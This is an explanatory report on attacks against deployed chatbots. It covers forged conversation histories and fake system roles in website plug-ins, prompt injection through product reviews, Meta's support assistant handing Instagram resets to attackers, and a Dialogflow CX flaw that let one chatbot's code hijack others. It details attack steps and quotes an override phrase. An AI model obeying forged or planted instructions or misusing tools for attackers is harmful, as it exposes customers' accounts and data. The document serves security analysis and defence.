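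A limit on attempts is useful if it covers all of an attacker's conversations. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a limit of five keeps the overall risk to about 5%. But if the shop allows 20 messages per conversation and an anonymous visitor can open 50 conversations, the attacker has 1,000 attempts. Counting attempts against the target, such as a particular customer's account, is safer because opening a new chat doesn't reset the count.

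Detecting and blocking an attacker can help even without a fixed limit on attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 5% chance that the company notices the attacker and blocks it permanently. The attacker then has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before it is blocked, however many attempts it is prepared to make. A block helps much less if the attacker can evade it with a new email address.

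### From the laboratory to a shop's chatbot

The targets in Hagendorff's experiment had a single standing instruction, "You are a helpful assistant". A shop's chatbot usually has more specific instructions, which may offer some protection. The team tested something similar by adding a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse if the conversation had turned towards anything harmful. With the reminder, only five of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 produced a top-scoring answer. The result is promising, but it covers only ten requests and one attacker, and the team did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less helpful. An attacker designed to get round the reminder might do better.

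Giving a chatbot a narrow task offers only limited protection. It may help against someone who wants free computer code, but handling refund requests, including undeserved ones, is part of a shop chatbot's job. The seller in the coffee market had a very narrow task and still made losing deals. Huang and colleagues cite a real case in which Wall Street Journal reporters used made-up reasons and fake documents to get free snacks from an AI system that ran a vending machine. An automated attacker could have written the same messages.

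Hiding the system prompt probably helps only a little, because an automated attacker works from the replies and can find out by trial and error which tools the chatbot has and what its refund limit is. This takes extra attempts, each of which counts towards any rate limit and is logged.

The laboratory targets had no staff to read those logs or to switch anything off. In the Chevrolet episode, people made more than 3,000 attempts in a weekend and had a handful of successes. If a handful means five, each attempt had about a one in 600 chance of success. The formula then gives a 3% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and an 81% chance in 1,000. But the formula holds only while the chatbot stays online, and Fullpath took the dealer's chatbot down soon after the screenshots began to spread.

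## A study of chatbot plug-ins on 10,000 websites

In most of these laboratory conversations, the attacker could write to its target only as a user. On thousands of real websites in 2024, visitors could also send messages that reached the model as if the company had written them. A team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, discovered this flaw while studying plug-ins, ready-made add-ons that put a chatbot on a website with little or no programming. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), the team's paper, also describes a second flaw, which lets strangers reach the chatbot through product reviews.

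### Finding the plug-ins and the websites

The researchers looked for plug-ins that connect a commercial language model to a website and let the owner customise the chatbot with the site's own content. They searched the plug-in marketplace for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and got 116 results. They excluded plug-ins with fewer than 50 installations, those that had no language model or used one only to write articles, and those they could not run or customise, which left seven. Through search engines and comparison articles, they found ten more that work on any website and usually require a subscription.

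The researchers left out enterprise products such as Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom because these are more expensive, more complex and, in their view, less prone to such flaws. They did not test this assumption, so their results may not apply to the products that larger companies use.

Each plug-in leaves a recognisable marker in a web page's code. The team searched for the 17 markers in the August 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 10,417 websites. Most were obscure, but 783 ranked among the million most popular, and the list included the sites of local governments, universities and international airports. By April 2025 the count had risen to 17,474.

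A site can have a marker without having a working chatbot, so in September 2024 the team checked 200 of the sites at random. Of these, 195 were online, 180 still had the marker, 162 showed a chatbot and 125 had one that answered. If the same share holds for the whole list, about 6,500 of the 10,417 websites had a working chatbot. Of the 37 chatbots that were visible but did not work, 30 used WordPress plug-ins. With these plug-ins, the website's owner pays the model's supplier directly, and 13 of the 30 had run out of OpenAI quota.

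### Conversation histories that a visitor can forge

A chatbot's software sends the language model the conversation history with each new message, because the model does not retain earlier ones. Without the history, the model could not answer a question such as "and when will it arrive?" Nine of the plug-ins kept this history on a server or in a continuous connection with the visitor's browser. The other eight left all or part of it in the browser, which sent it back with each message.

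These eight plug-ins did not check whether the conversation history had changed. Each message in the history is labelled "system" for the company's instructions, "assistant" for the chatbot's replies or "user" for the visitor's messages. A visitor who sends messages from their own program can rewrite both the messages and their labels. They could make it look as though the chatbot had already promised a discount, or add a system message with new instructions. Seven of the plug-ins accepted forged system and assistant messages, and one accepted only forged assistant messages.

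An AI agent that has worked out the message format can forge a conversation history as easily as it can send an ordinary message. The deploying company would have trouble noticing, because none of the eight plug-ins showed the forged messages in its dashboard. For three of the plug-ins, the company could have found the messages in the model supplier's logs.

To test forging in practice, the team tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 live chatbots that used the most common plug-in. A plain request succeeded 1% of the time. A forged message claiming that engineers were debugging the chatbot succeeded 56% of the time when placed in the system role and 55% in the assistant role. In total, 219 of the 300 chatbots revealed what looked like their system prompt.

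Some of this difference may be due to the wording, since the plain request had no cover story. The team also had no original prompts to compare the replies with, and counted any reply with at least three sentences that read like instructions as a leak. The leaks probably did little damage, since about three-quarters of the prompts were close to publicly available templates, and 31% were exact copies.

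### The instruction hierarchy and why forged roles defeat it

Suppliers train their models to give some roles priority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method at OpenAI. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results, such as web pages.

The training teaches a model to follow an instruction only if it fits the higher-priority ones. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, it should do so. If the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, as in the Chevrolet episode, it should answer as though it had never seen the order, or refuse if it can't do that. Wallace and colleagues used a language model to produce examples of both kinds and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on them. The model's defence against attempts to extract its system prompt improved by 63%, but it also refused some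 harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a separate role for developers. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the roles as system, developer, user and tool, and express the rule mathematically. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the role ranked *i*. Working down from the highest role:

- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets
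- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Each role can therefore narrow the replies that the higher roles allow, but the model ignores any instruction that would leave no permitted reply. For example, if a shop's instructions rule out discounts, a customer can still get replies in Spanish by asking for them, but the model ignores a demand for a discount because no permitted reply offers one.

All of this depends on correct labels, because the model can't check who wrote a message and has only the label that the software attached. Wallace and colleagues assumed that only the application's developer could supply system messages, and a plug-in that accepts forged ones breaks this assumption. The training then helps the attacker, because the model has learned to obey the system role. If the genuine and forged instructions conflict, the ranking doesn't determine which one the model should follow, since both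 have the same rank.

Better training does help against a related trick, in which a user writes something that looks like a system message inside their own message. Guo and colleagues, whose tests included this trick, trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles, and its average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The fake system message still has the "user" label, so the model can learn not to treat it as a system message, whereas in a forged history the label itself is false.

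### Reviews as a way into the chatbot

Fifteen of the 17 plug-ins could collect text from the owner's website for the chatbot to use in its answers. They took in all the visible text on a page without separating the company's product descriptions from its customers' reviews. An attacker could therefore use a review for indirect prompt injection, without forging a request.

Seven of the plug-ins made this worse by giving the collected text to the model as a system message, so a stranger's review had the same rank as the shop's own instructions. Planted text can keep working until somebody removes it, and only two plug-ins showed in their dashboards which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

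To find out how many shops were exposed, the researchers randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots that used the most common plug-in. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots up to five questions about particular reviews, and 13 gave specific details from them.

The exposed shops made up 13% of the sample and more than a third of the shops that displayed reviews. Because the sample was small, the true share for this plug-in could be from about 8% to 21%, not counting errors in the test itself. The test probably missed some exposed shops, because several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The researchers planted nothing on any website, so they measured only whether outsiders' text reached the chatbot.

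Earlier stages of the project produced similar but less complete figures. In a talk also titled *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya put the share of exposed shops at 12%. In the poster *Wild Chatbots*, Landerer, Martinez and colleagues reported that, of 28 websites they checked, one had poisoned content and two were at risk, but they did not describe the poisoned site.

There is little sign so far that attackers use reviews this way on a large scale. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and found 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems. Website operators had written about 81% of them, and only 220, or 1.8%, were in visitors' comments and posts. The search relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed reviews containing instructions in ordinary language.

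Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing such instructions. The models obeyed the instructions at most 8% of the time. Smaller models that received the page as plain text obeyed most often, while keeping the page's structure reduced compliance to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The chatbot plug-ins mostly strip out this structure, so they lose that protection. The instructions tested were mostly generic, and an attacker who writes a review for a particular shop's chatbot may succeed more often.

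### Testing the attacks on a simulated shop

Kaya's team built a copy of a typical chatbot and filled it with 35 product pages from Nalgene, a water bottle company. They tested five models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short computer program or misuse a tool. The researchers wrote five versions of each attack with ChatGPT's help and chose the one that worked best in trials. They did not try more advanced methods.

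They also compared three system prompts based on ones they had found on real websites. The basic prompt gave the chatbot the role of a sales agent, the hardened one added a ban on tasks outside that role, and the strictest one specifically prohibited coding. The table shows the average success rates over ten runs of each combination. Forged system messages were possible only with OpenAI's models, because the others accept just one system message at the start of a conversation.

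| Attacker's goal | System prompt | Forged system message (5 models) | Forged assistant message (11 models) | Ordinary user message (11 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Basic | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Hardened | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| Reveal the system prompt | Strictest | 60% | 42% | 1% |
| Write a program | Basic | 98% | 59% | 10% |
| Write a program | Hardened | 62% | 38% | 0% |
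| Write a program | Strictest | 24% | 15% | 0% |
| Misuse a tool | Basic | 30% | 48% | 37% |
| Misuse a tool | Hardened | 40% | 67% | 38% |
| Misuse a tool | Strictest | 60% | 71% | 37% |

Kaya and colleagues' summary puts the success rate for unrelated tasks such as coding at 25–100% when an attacker could break the role boundaries and 0–25% when the boundaries held. These ranges only loosely match the detailed results, in which forged assistant messages succeeded just 15% of the time against the strictest prompt and ordinary user messages never averaged more than 10%. The paper reports about 20% for user messages against the basic prompt, but the detailed results show 11 successes in 110 attempts, all against two Gemini models. Both sets of figures show that forging a role makes it much easier to get unrelated work out of the chatbot.

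Attempts against a given model often succeeded in all ten runs or in none, so the averages largely reflect how many models were vulnerable to one particular wording. They do not give the probability that a single attempt against a given shop will succeed.

### Why hardened prompts did less to protect tools

A rule against unrelated tasks covers a request for a computer program, which is easy to recognise as outside a water-bottle seller's job. The experiment's tool for posting to Slack, a workplace messaging service, was harder to protect because the chatbot was supposed to use it to notify staff when a customer mentioned certain topics. The attacker tried to make the chatbot send a malicious web address to a channel that the whole company could read. This differed from a legitimate notification only in its channel and content, and the hardened prompt had no rule about either.

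When the attack on the tool used forged messages, it succeeded more often under the hardened prompts. The researchers do not explain why, and with so few models, the difference may be due to chance. They conclude that protecting the system prompt and protecting the instructions for tools are largely separate tasks.

The choice of model affected tool misuse more than the system prompt did. Ordinary user messages made the Gemini models misuse the tool every time, the Anthropic models 33–40% of the time and the OpenAI models at most 2% of the time. Nearly all of Anthropic's failures came from its small Haiku 3.5 model. No supplier was best at everything. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's models ever wrote a program in response to an ordinary user message, but forged assistant messages made Claude Sonnet 4 misuse the tool in every run.

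The team tested planted reviews separately. A harmless customer asked about a bottle, and a planted review contained an instruction to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. The attack succeeded in 6–13% of runs on average when the software passed the review to the model as a tool result, the lowest-ranked type of input, and in 28–41% when it added the review to the end of the system prompt. Putting markers around the retrieved text helped OpenAI's models in particular. But Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the review in six to eight of ten runs even when the text was marked and passed as a tool result.

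Real chatbots have more dangerous tools than the ones the researchers tested. The most common plug-in introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots using them, 42 of which had tools built by the website's own developers. Information leaked by the plug-in suggested that these custom tools included order lookups, database access and password recovery. The researchers did not try to misuse them, since this could have changed real data, and they could not see what checks the developers had written. They expect the custom tools to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, but have not confirmed this.

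### The proposed defences

The most direct way to stop forged histories is to keep the history on a server, where visitors can't alter it. Alternatively, the server can sign each message with a secret key and reject any message whose signature doesn't match. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) reports that checks on stored histories detected all 126 alterations for each model, without false alarms. This is unsurprising, because such checks compare codes rather than rely on a model's judgement. They can't detect a malicious request in a genuine customer message.

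Kaya's team developed two defences. The first, UGCBuster, finds the parts of a web page that outsiders have written. It groups the text by its position in the page's code and uses a language model to look for signs of reviews or comments, such as usernames and dates. The website's owner can then keep those parts out of the chatbot's documents. On three pages from each of ten shops, UGCBuster found the right parts with one false alarm, at a cost of about five cents a page. The team did not report testing it against reviews written to mislead its language model.

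The other defence uses a language model to rewrite the instructions for each tool. For the Slack tool, the new instructions were to use only the channel and topics that the company had chosen. Attacks then succeeded 40–75% less often. This improvement takes little effort, but an attack that used to work every time could still work 25–60% of the time. If the software that sends the notification had set the channel itself, no message to the chatbot could have changed it.

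Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an academic conference, accepted the paper but noted that nobody knew how well the defences would withstand an attacker who adapted to them.

### The ethics of the tests

Experimenting on live websites raises the problem of consent. The researchers put their contact details in each request and published a web page that explained the project and how to opt out. They kept the data within the team, used only their own temporary chat sessions and changed nothing on the websites except to add log entries. They reported the flaw to the plug-in's maker through its bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws.

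But that programme belonged to the plug-in's maker, and the owners of the 300 websites had not agreed to the tests in advance. An owner could opt out only after noticing the requests, and the plug-in's dashboard did not show the forged messages. The tests could also use a little of the owners' paid allowance. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of finding a flaw on thousands of websites, though some owners might disagree.

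### What the vendors fixed

In October 2024 the team told all eight vendors about the forged histories. Four replied within three days. The maker of the most common plug-in moved the history to its own servers and introduced stricter system prompts by December. The maker of the second most common plug-in replied that some customers' setups relied on modifying messages. It did not fix the flaw but began logging a warning when it detected a forgery. The study reports no fix from the other six.

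The researchers also warned the makers of these two leading plug-ins about reviews, but neither had acted by the time of publication. Another plug-in, on more than 130 websites, exposed the website owner's OpenAI key in the visitor's browser. Anyone who found the key could use the model at the owner's expense. The plug-in's maker fixed this only partly, even after a second warning.

The often-quoted figure of 8,000 vulnerable websites dates from August 2024, before any of these repairs. About half of those websites used the plug-in that its maker later fixed. The other seven plug-ins were on about 3,800 websites at the time and about 5,700 by April 2025, although many of the chatbots on those 5,700 sites may not have worked.

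Searching page code for markers also misses chatbots that run entirely on a server, as they often do on website builders such as Wix. The figures for exposed shops, leaked prompts and active tools all come from one plug-in. The study identifies the plug-ins only by number, so shop owners can't check whether theirs is one of them.

In November 2026, Giovanny and colleagues repeated the finding that eight of the 17 plug-ins failed to protect conversation histories, although the most common one had been fixed nearly two years earlier. They did not scan the websites again, so their paper does not show how many chatbots still accept a forged history.

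## Meta's support assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

The Santa Barbara researchers found chatbots with tools for recovering passwords but did not try to misuse them. In spring 2026, attackers used such a tool to take over accounts on Instagram, which Meta owns, by asking Meta's support chatbot for a password reset. Meta later reported that 20,225 people were affected.

### What the assistant could do

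Instagram users who lose access to their accounts have long had trouble reaching a human at Meta. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It had also changed account recovery so that its systems were better at recognising a user's usual device and locations, and users could record a selfie video to prove their identity.

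On 19 March 2026 Meta began offering the assistant on Facebook and Instagram, wherever its AI was available. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically reply in under five seconds. On Facebook the assistant could reset passwords, change privacy and profile settings and report scams, and Meta planned to add these actions on Instagram. Meta's *Customer support*, an undated product page, also lists changing a user's contact information.

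Meta also started to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, at first only in selected cases in the US and Canada. These users are the hardest to serve safely because they have no logged-in session to show which account the server may change, and anybody can claim to be the account's owner. The assistant must be able to start a reset for people who haven't logged in, so their identity has to be established in some other way.

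### How the attackers got in

Krebs on Security (2026) described a video of the method that pro-Iranian hackers published on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, a service that hides a user's real location, to appear near the account owner's home. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.

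The assistant offered a password reset once the attacker had typed the code into the chat, according to The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026). The code did not verify that the attacker owned the account. It showed only that the attacker could read messages sent to their own email address, which had no connection to the account.

The false location probably helped because Meta treats a familiar location as a sign that the visitor is the owner. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that some attackers also faced a selfie check, which they passed with videos generated from the owner's public photos. This detail comes from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, and Meta's later account of the incident does not mention it.

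The attackers took over the dormant account of the Obama White House and the account of John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, and briefly posted pro-Iranian images on both. They also took over the beauty retailer Sephora's account. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes, according to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Other victims complained that they couldn't reach a human.

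Some of the thefts were for money. Short usernames are scarce, and buyers pay a lot for them. The hackers claimed those they had taken were worth more than half a million dollars.

### What Meta found and fixed

According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company discovered the flaw on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. It also cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the users of all potentially affected accounts prove their identity again. On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* made the attacks widely known. The Decoder dates the first fix to 29 May, but Meta's date seems more reliable because it comes from a formal letter to a state official.

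By then the attacks had been going on for more than six weeks. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April. Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, which cites 404 Media.

The figure of 20,225 people, which also comes from Maine's notice, is probably a maximum, although Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, treats it as a minimum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta describes that state's count of 37 as an upper bound because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners. The total presumably uses the same method. It also leaves out accounts that the attackers could not enter after resetting the passwords.

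Maine's notice doesn't specify whether the total is worldwide. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population and 67 of the affected users, which suggests roughly 6,700 nationwide. The total is three times as large, so it probably includes users abroad, unless the attackers concentrated on other states.

Reports conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, protected accounts. The Decoder reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely. But the hackers said their method failed against accounts that used it, and they had little reason to invent a weakness in a method they were advertising. Meta's letter supports their account. Engadget reported that attackers could request a reset for a protected account but could not take it over, which reconciles most of the reports.

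Some users reported further thefts after Meta announced the fix, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Developers claimed that Meta had only removed a button from the app and left the server's endpoints open. Nobody has confirmed their claim, which contradicts Meta's letter.

### Whether this was prompt injection

The Indian Express and experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack prompt injection, meaning that the attackers' words made the model do something it was not supposed to do. The alternative explanation is that Meta's server let the reset go ahead without checking who had asked for it, so the attackers needed no clever wording. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without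 privileged access controls".

In the video that 404 Media quotes, the attacker gives a username and a new email address, asks the assistant to link them and promises to send the code. The attacker implies that the account is theirs, but doesn't try to override the assistant's instructions or invent an elaborate story. This wording favours the second explanation, although a published video may leave out earlier attempts that failed.

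The assistant's system prompt would also help to settle the question, but Meta has not published it. If the prompt restricted the model to the email address on file, even a polite request that got it to use another address was a direct prompt injection. If the prompt contained no such rule, the model did what it was set up to do. Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended", which fits the second possibility, but the company wants to relaunch the tool and so has an interest in describing it that way.

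The best evidence points to a fault on the server. In its letter, Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the address given in the chat matched the one on the account. No outsider has published an examination of the code, but Meta's explanation is more credible because the company was admitting that it had left out a basic check. Meta promised to repair that check, and its letter does not mention changing the model's instructions.

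A direct test would be to send the same reset request to the server without using the chatbot. If the server accepted it, the model's judgement would have been irrelevant. The developers' claims about open endpoints suggest that the server would have accepted it, but those claims are unconfirmed.

There is strong evidence that a check was missing, but the model's part in the failure is unclear. The model may have broken its instructions, and the server may then have failed to catch the mistake. A better model would not have been a reliable fix, because a thief might send exactly the same message as an owner who had lost access to an old email address, and the model cannot tell them apart from the words alone.

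Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff.

### The reset as a confused deputy

The Decoder reports both the prompt injection explanation and The CyberSec Guru's description of the attack as a confused deputy, in which someone uses the authority of a program that has more power than they do. The confused deputy description fits the known facts without assuming anything about the system prompt. The table follows Meta's account of the reset and shows what would change if the server checked the address.

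| Step | Without the check | With the check on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker gives the assistant the owner's username and the attacker's email address. | The attacker does the same. |
| 2 | The assistant asks the recovery software for a reset and passes on both details. | The assistant does the same. |
| 3 | The software does not compare the address with the one on the account. | The software compares the addresses, finds that they differ and rejects the request. |
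| 4 | The software sends a reset link to the attacker. | The software sends no link. |
| 5 | The attacker sets a new password and logs in, unless the owner uses two-factor authentication. | The owner's password stays the same. |

The assistant is the deputy here. Meta allowed it to start resets for people who were locked out, but the attacker had no power over the account. At step 3, the software should have checked whether the person in the chat was entitled to the account. Instead, it accepted the request because the assistant was authorised to make it. With that check in place, the attack would stop at step 3 even if the assistant made the same mistake at step 2.

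A stricter design would let the assistant's tool accept only a username, not an email address. The server would then look up the address on file and send the link there. At worst, an attacker could make the server send the owner an unexpected email.

Either design fails if the attacker can first change the address on file, because the server will then find the attacker's address there and the check will pass. The server therefore has to require proof of identity before it changes contact details. In most press accounts, the assistant linked the new address to the account before the reset, while Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that did not belong to the account. Meta has promised to compare the address with "existing account information" before any reset begins, which would be enough only if nobody could alter that information through the same chat.

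The check also shuts out owners who no longer have access to their old email address, some of the people who most need help with recovery. The Decoder suggests sending a notification to a device the owner has already verified. A selfie video would also work for many people, but it is weaker proof if attackers can generate one from public photos. Manual review by Meta's staff takes days, according to The CyberSec Guru.

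Whichever proof Meta chooses, the server has to record the result itself. If the server relied on the model to report that a user had passed the check, an attacker would only need to persuade the model to report it. In the riskiest cases, the server could also notify the old address and wait a day or two before making the change, to give the real owner time to object. The delay would annoy honest users, but less than losing their accounts would.

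### If an AI agent had made the requests

Reuters could not identify the attackers, and none of the reports shows that an AI agent was among them. Any claim about what an agent would have changed is therefore an inference.

An AI agent would probably have worked faster and reached more accounts. Between 17 April and 31 May, 20,225 thefts would average about 460 a day, or one every three minutes. The real pace must have varied, and the total is probably too high, but one person could hardly have kept this up by hand for six weeks. A program could have run in several copies at once, and the support assistant's quick replies would have helped it keep pace.

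However, a fixed sequence of messages doesn't require a language model, and an ordinary script could have sent it for less money. An agent would be more useful if the conversation varied, for example because the assistant asked an unexpected question. The agent could also look for valuable usernames and work out roughly where their owners lived.

The method already took people little effort. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* points out that the attackers needed no phishing link, malware or SIM swap, in which a thief gets a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card. Those methods usually take some work for each victim. If attackers automated their side of the chat, another theft might take only a few short messages, which would make it worthwhile to steal accounts that previously weren't worth the time.

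Limiting attempts against each account, which helps against a persistent attacker, would have done little here, because the attacker needed only one attempt per account if the request nearly always worked. Meta would have had to watch for a pattern across accounts, such as many resets going to addresses that had never belonged to the users.

The missing check would have been the same fault whether a person, a script or an agent exploited it. With the check in place, this route fails however many times an agent tries it, and the agent would have to get into the owner's mailbox or find another weakness in Meta's account recovery.

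## The Dialogflow CX flaw that let one chatbot take over others

A flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building text and voice chatbots, let an attacker control several of a company's chatbots at once. The attacker first needed a permission that companies normally give only to their own developers, whereas the Instagram thieves needed only a chat window but got just one account per request. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, described it in *Rogue Agent* (2026). Google calls the chatbots on this platform "agents", and the title refers to a chatbot that an attacker has tampered with, not one that misbehaves on its own.

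### Playbooks, Code Blocks and projects

Companies use Dialogflow CX for customer support, banking and healthcare chatbots. Developers can write playbooks for these chatbots. A playbook is a set of instructions in ordinary language for handling a conversation, for example by taking a customer's order and then placing it.

Since April 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*, developers have also been able to add Code Blocks to a playbook. These are short Python programs that run during the conversation. A Code Block can give the model a new function to call, run automatically (for example, each time before the model chooses its next step), or make the chatbot send a fixed reply. A bank might use a fixed reply to make sure that customers always get a legal warning in the same words.

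A Code Block can read the conversation so far and use the chatbot's tools, as Google Cloud's *Code block system library* explains. But Code Blocks could not connect directly to outside systems or contain anything that stores data, according to Google Cloud's *Code blocks*.

Companies that use Google Cloud keep their chatbots, databases and other resources in projects. A company might have one project for testing and another for its live services. According to Google Cloud's *Organize resources*, a project helps to isolate resources and control who can use them, and one project can't reach another's resources unless the company links their networks. Several chatbots can share a project, and the company can limit a developer's role to one of them, according to Google Cloud's *Access control*.

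### From the first chatbot to the second

Suppose an insurer has two chatbots in one project, both with Code Blocks. One gives the opening hours of its branches and the other handles claims. A freelance developer has permission to edit only the first. Before Google's fix, an attack could have gone as follows:

1. The attacker takes over the freelancer's account and adds a Code Block to the opening-hours chatbot. This requires only the permission to update that chatbot's playbooks.
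2. The Code Block runs during a conversation. Varonis found no restrictions on what its code could do.
3. The code runs in an environment on Google's servers. All the chatbots in the project that use Code Blocks share this environment, including the claims chatbot.
4. A file in the environment prepares and runs every Code Block. The attacker's code has enough power to change this file, and replaces it with an altered copy.
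5. A policyholder writes to the claims chatbot. That chatbot's own, harmless Code Block now runs through the altered file, which sends the conversation to the attacker.
6. The altered file can also make the claims chatbot ask the policyholder to log in again. If the policyholder types a password into the chat, the attacker receives it with the rest of the conversation.
7. The attacker puts the original Code Block back in the opening-hours chatbot. The altered file keeps running.

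The attacker never edits the claims chatbot and does not need to manipulate a language model. The false login request comes from the altered file, not from the model, so the checks against prompt injection that Google had offered since September 2024 could not have stopped this attack. The policyholder would have little reason to doubt a request that appeared in the insurer's own chat window. Matthew Radolec of Varonis told Axios that users could have given away passwords, insurance information or financial data.

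Reading a conversation and forcing a reply are ordinary features of Code Blocks, and developers need them. The fault was that one chatbot's code could use these features on another chatbot's customers. Running each chatbot in a separate environment would have prevented this at step 3, and preventing Code Blocks from changing the file would have stopped this particular attack at step 4.

The damage might have gone beyond conversations, because a normal Code Block can use its chatbot's tools. The altered file could presumably have used them too, for instance to look up a claim or change a policyholder's bank details. Varonis does not report trying this or say how long the altered file would last. Restarting the environment might well have restored the original.

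### Why the owner's logs did not show it

The insurer's records of its chatbots are in Cloud Logging, Google's logging service, which recorded neither the change to the file nor the code that the attacker had put in it. The file was on a server that Google managed and the insurer could not inspect. Once the attacker had restored the original Code Block, the settings page also looked normal.

According to The Hacker News, the audit logs could still show that someone had updated a playbook, and the messages from failed requests might contain errors caused by the malicious code. But the log entry for the playbook did not record exactly what had changed. It would show a freelancer updating the chatbot they were hired to update, so the insurer would need another sign of the attack, such as an unfamiliar network address or an update at three in the morning.

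These entries would also belong to a chatbot other than the one handling claims. If policyholders complained about strange login requests, the insurer would examine the claims chatbot first and find that nobody had changed its playbooks.

### A way around the network perimeter

Varonis found two more weaknesses, either of which an attacker could use without replacing the file. The first was that Code Blocks ran in an environment that could connect to any address on the internet. This environment was outside the perimeter that a company can set with VPC Service Controls, a Google Cloud feature, to keep data from leaving its cloud services.

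The researchers put a chatbot inside such a perimeter and got its Code Block to contact their own server. The server could also send data back, so an attacker could have used the connection to send new commands. The documented ban on direct connections evidently did not block them. Google's example was a popular Python library that developers could not use, but Varonis used a different library that was already installed.

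The perimeter therefore failed even where the insurer had only one chatbot. A developer could have accidentally sent customers' data outside it, and the insurer would still have believed that the perimeter prevented this.

### A reachable credential

The second weakness was that Code Blocks could reach the environment's metadata service, an internal address from which programs on a cloud server can get information and credentials. Varonis used it to obtain access tokens for a service account, which is an account used by a program rather than a person. The account belonged to Google, not the customer.

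The account had few privileges, so the tokens were of little immediate use. Varonis argues that code written by customers should never be able to reach such credentials, because Google might later give the account more privileges without considering who else could use it. This attack has not been demonstrated, but the concern is reasonable. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gained much greater access in Vertex AI, another Google product for building AI systems. The team gained privileged access to data in a customer's project and to restricted source code in a Google project.

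### Who could have used the flaw

Someone using the chatbot as a customer could not have started this attack, because customers can't edit playbooks. The Hacker News concludes that a realistic attacker would have been a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. An outside AI agent could have taken over an account if it had found a developer's credentials, and attackers have already used agents to search GitHub for passwords and keys published by mistake.

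The number of accounts that could have served as a starting point depends on how a company grants permissions. According to Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy*, a role granted for a whole organisation or folder also applies to every project inside it. If a company had given all its developers a broad editing role, any of their accounts would have been enough.

The shared environment served a single project, so the flaw did not let an attacker cross from one company to another. Within that project, the method reached only chatbots with Code Blocks, although Varonis writes in places that attackers could control every chatbot. A February 2026 entry in Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a separate flaw, in Vertex AI Experiments, that did let an attacker without any login run code in another customer's environment.

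Varonis tested the method only in its own Google Cloud environment and knew of no attacks that had used it. Its researchers were outsiders and the logs recorded little, so they could hardly have seen one. Google ran the environment, so it was better placed to look for attacks.

### The fix and Google's account

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a full one in June. Varonis published its findings on 7 July. If the flaw had existed since Google introduced Code Blocks, about a year passed before the first fix.

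In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, a Google Cloud spokesperson said that "the underlying issue has been fully mitigated" and that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise". The spokesperson did not describe what Google had examined or changed, so customers can't tell whether each chatbot now has its own environment or whether Google only made the file harder to change.

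The spokesperson also said customers did not need to do anything, whereas Varonis writes that both companies recommend checking for suspicious playbook updates. Both can be true if Google meant that customers did not need to install the fix. An insurer that wants to know whether someone attacked it before June 2026 still has to check for those updates.

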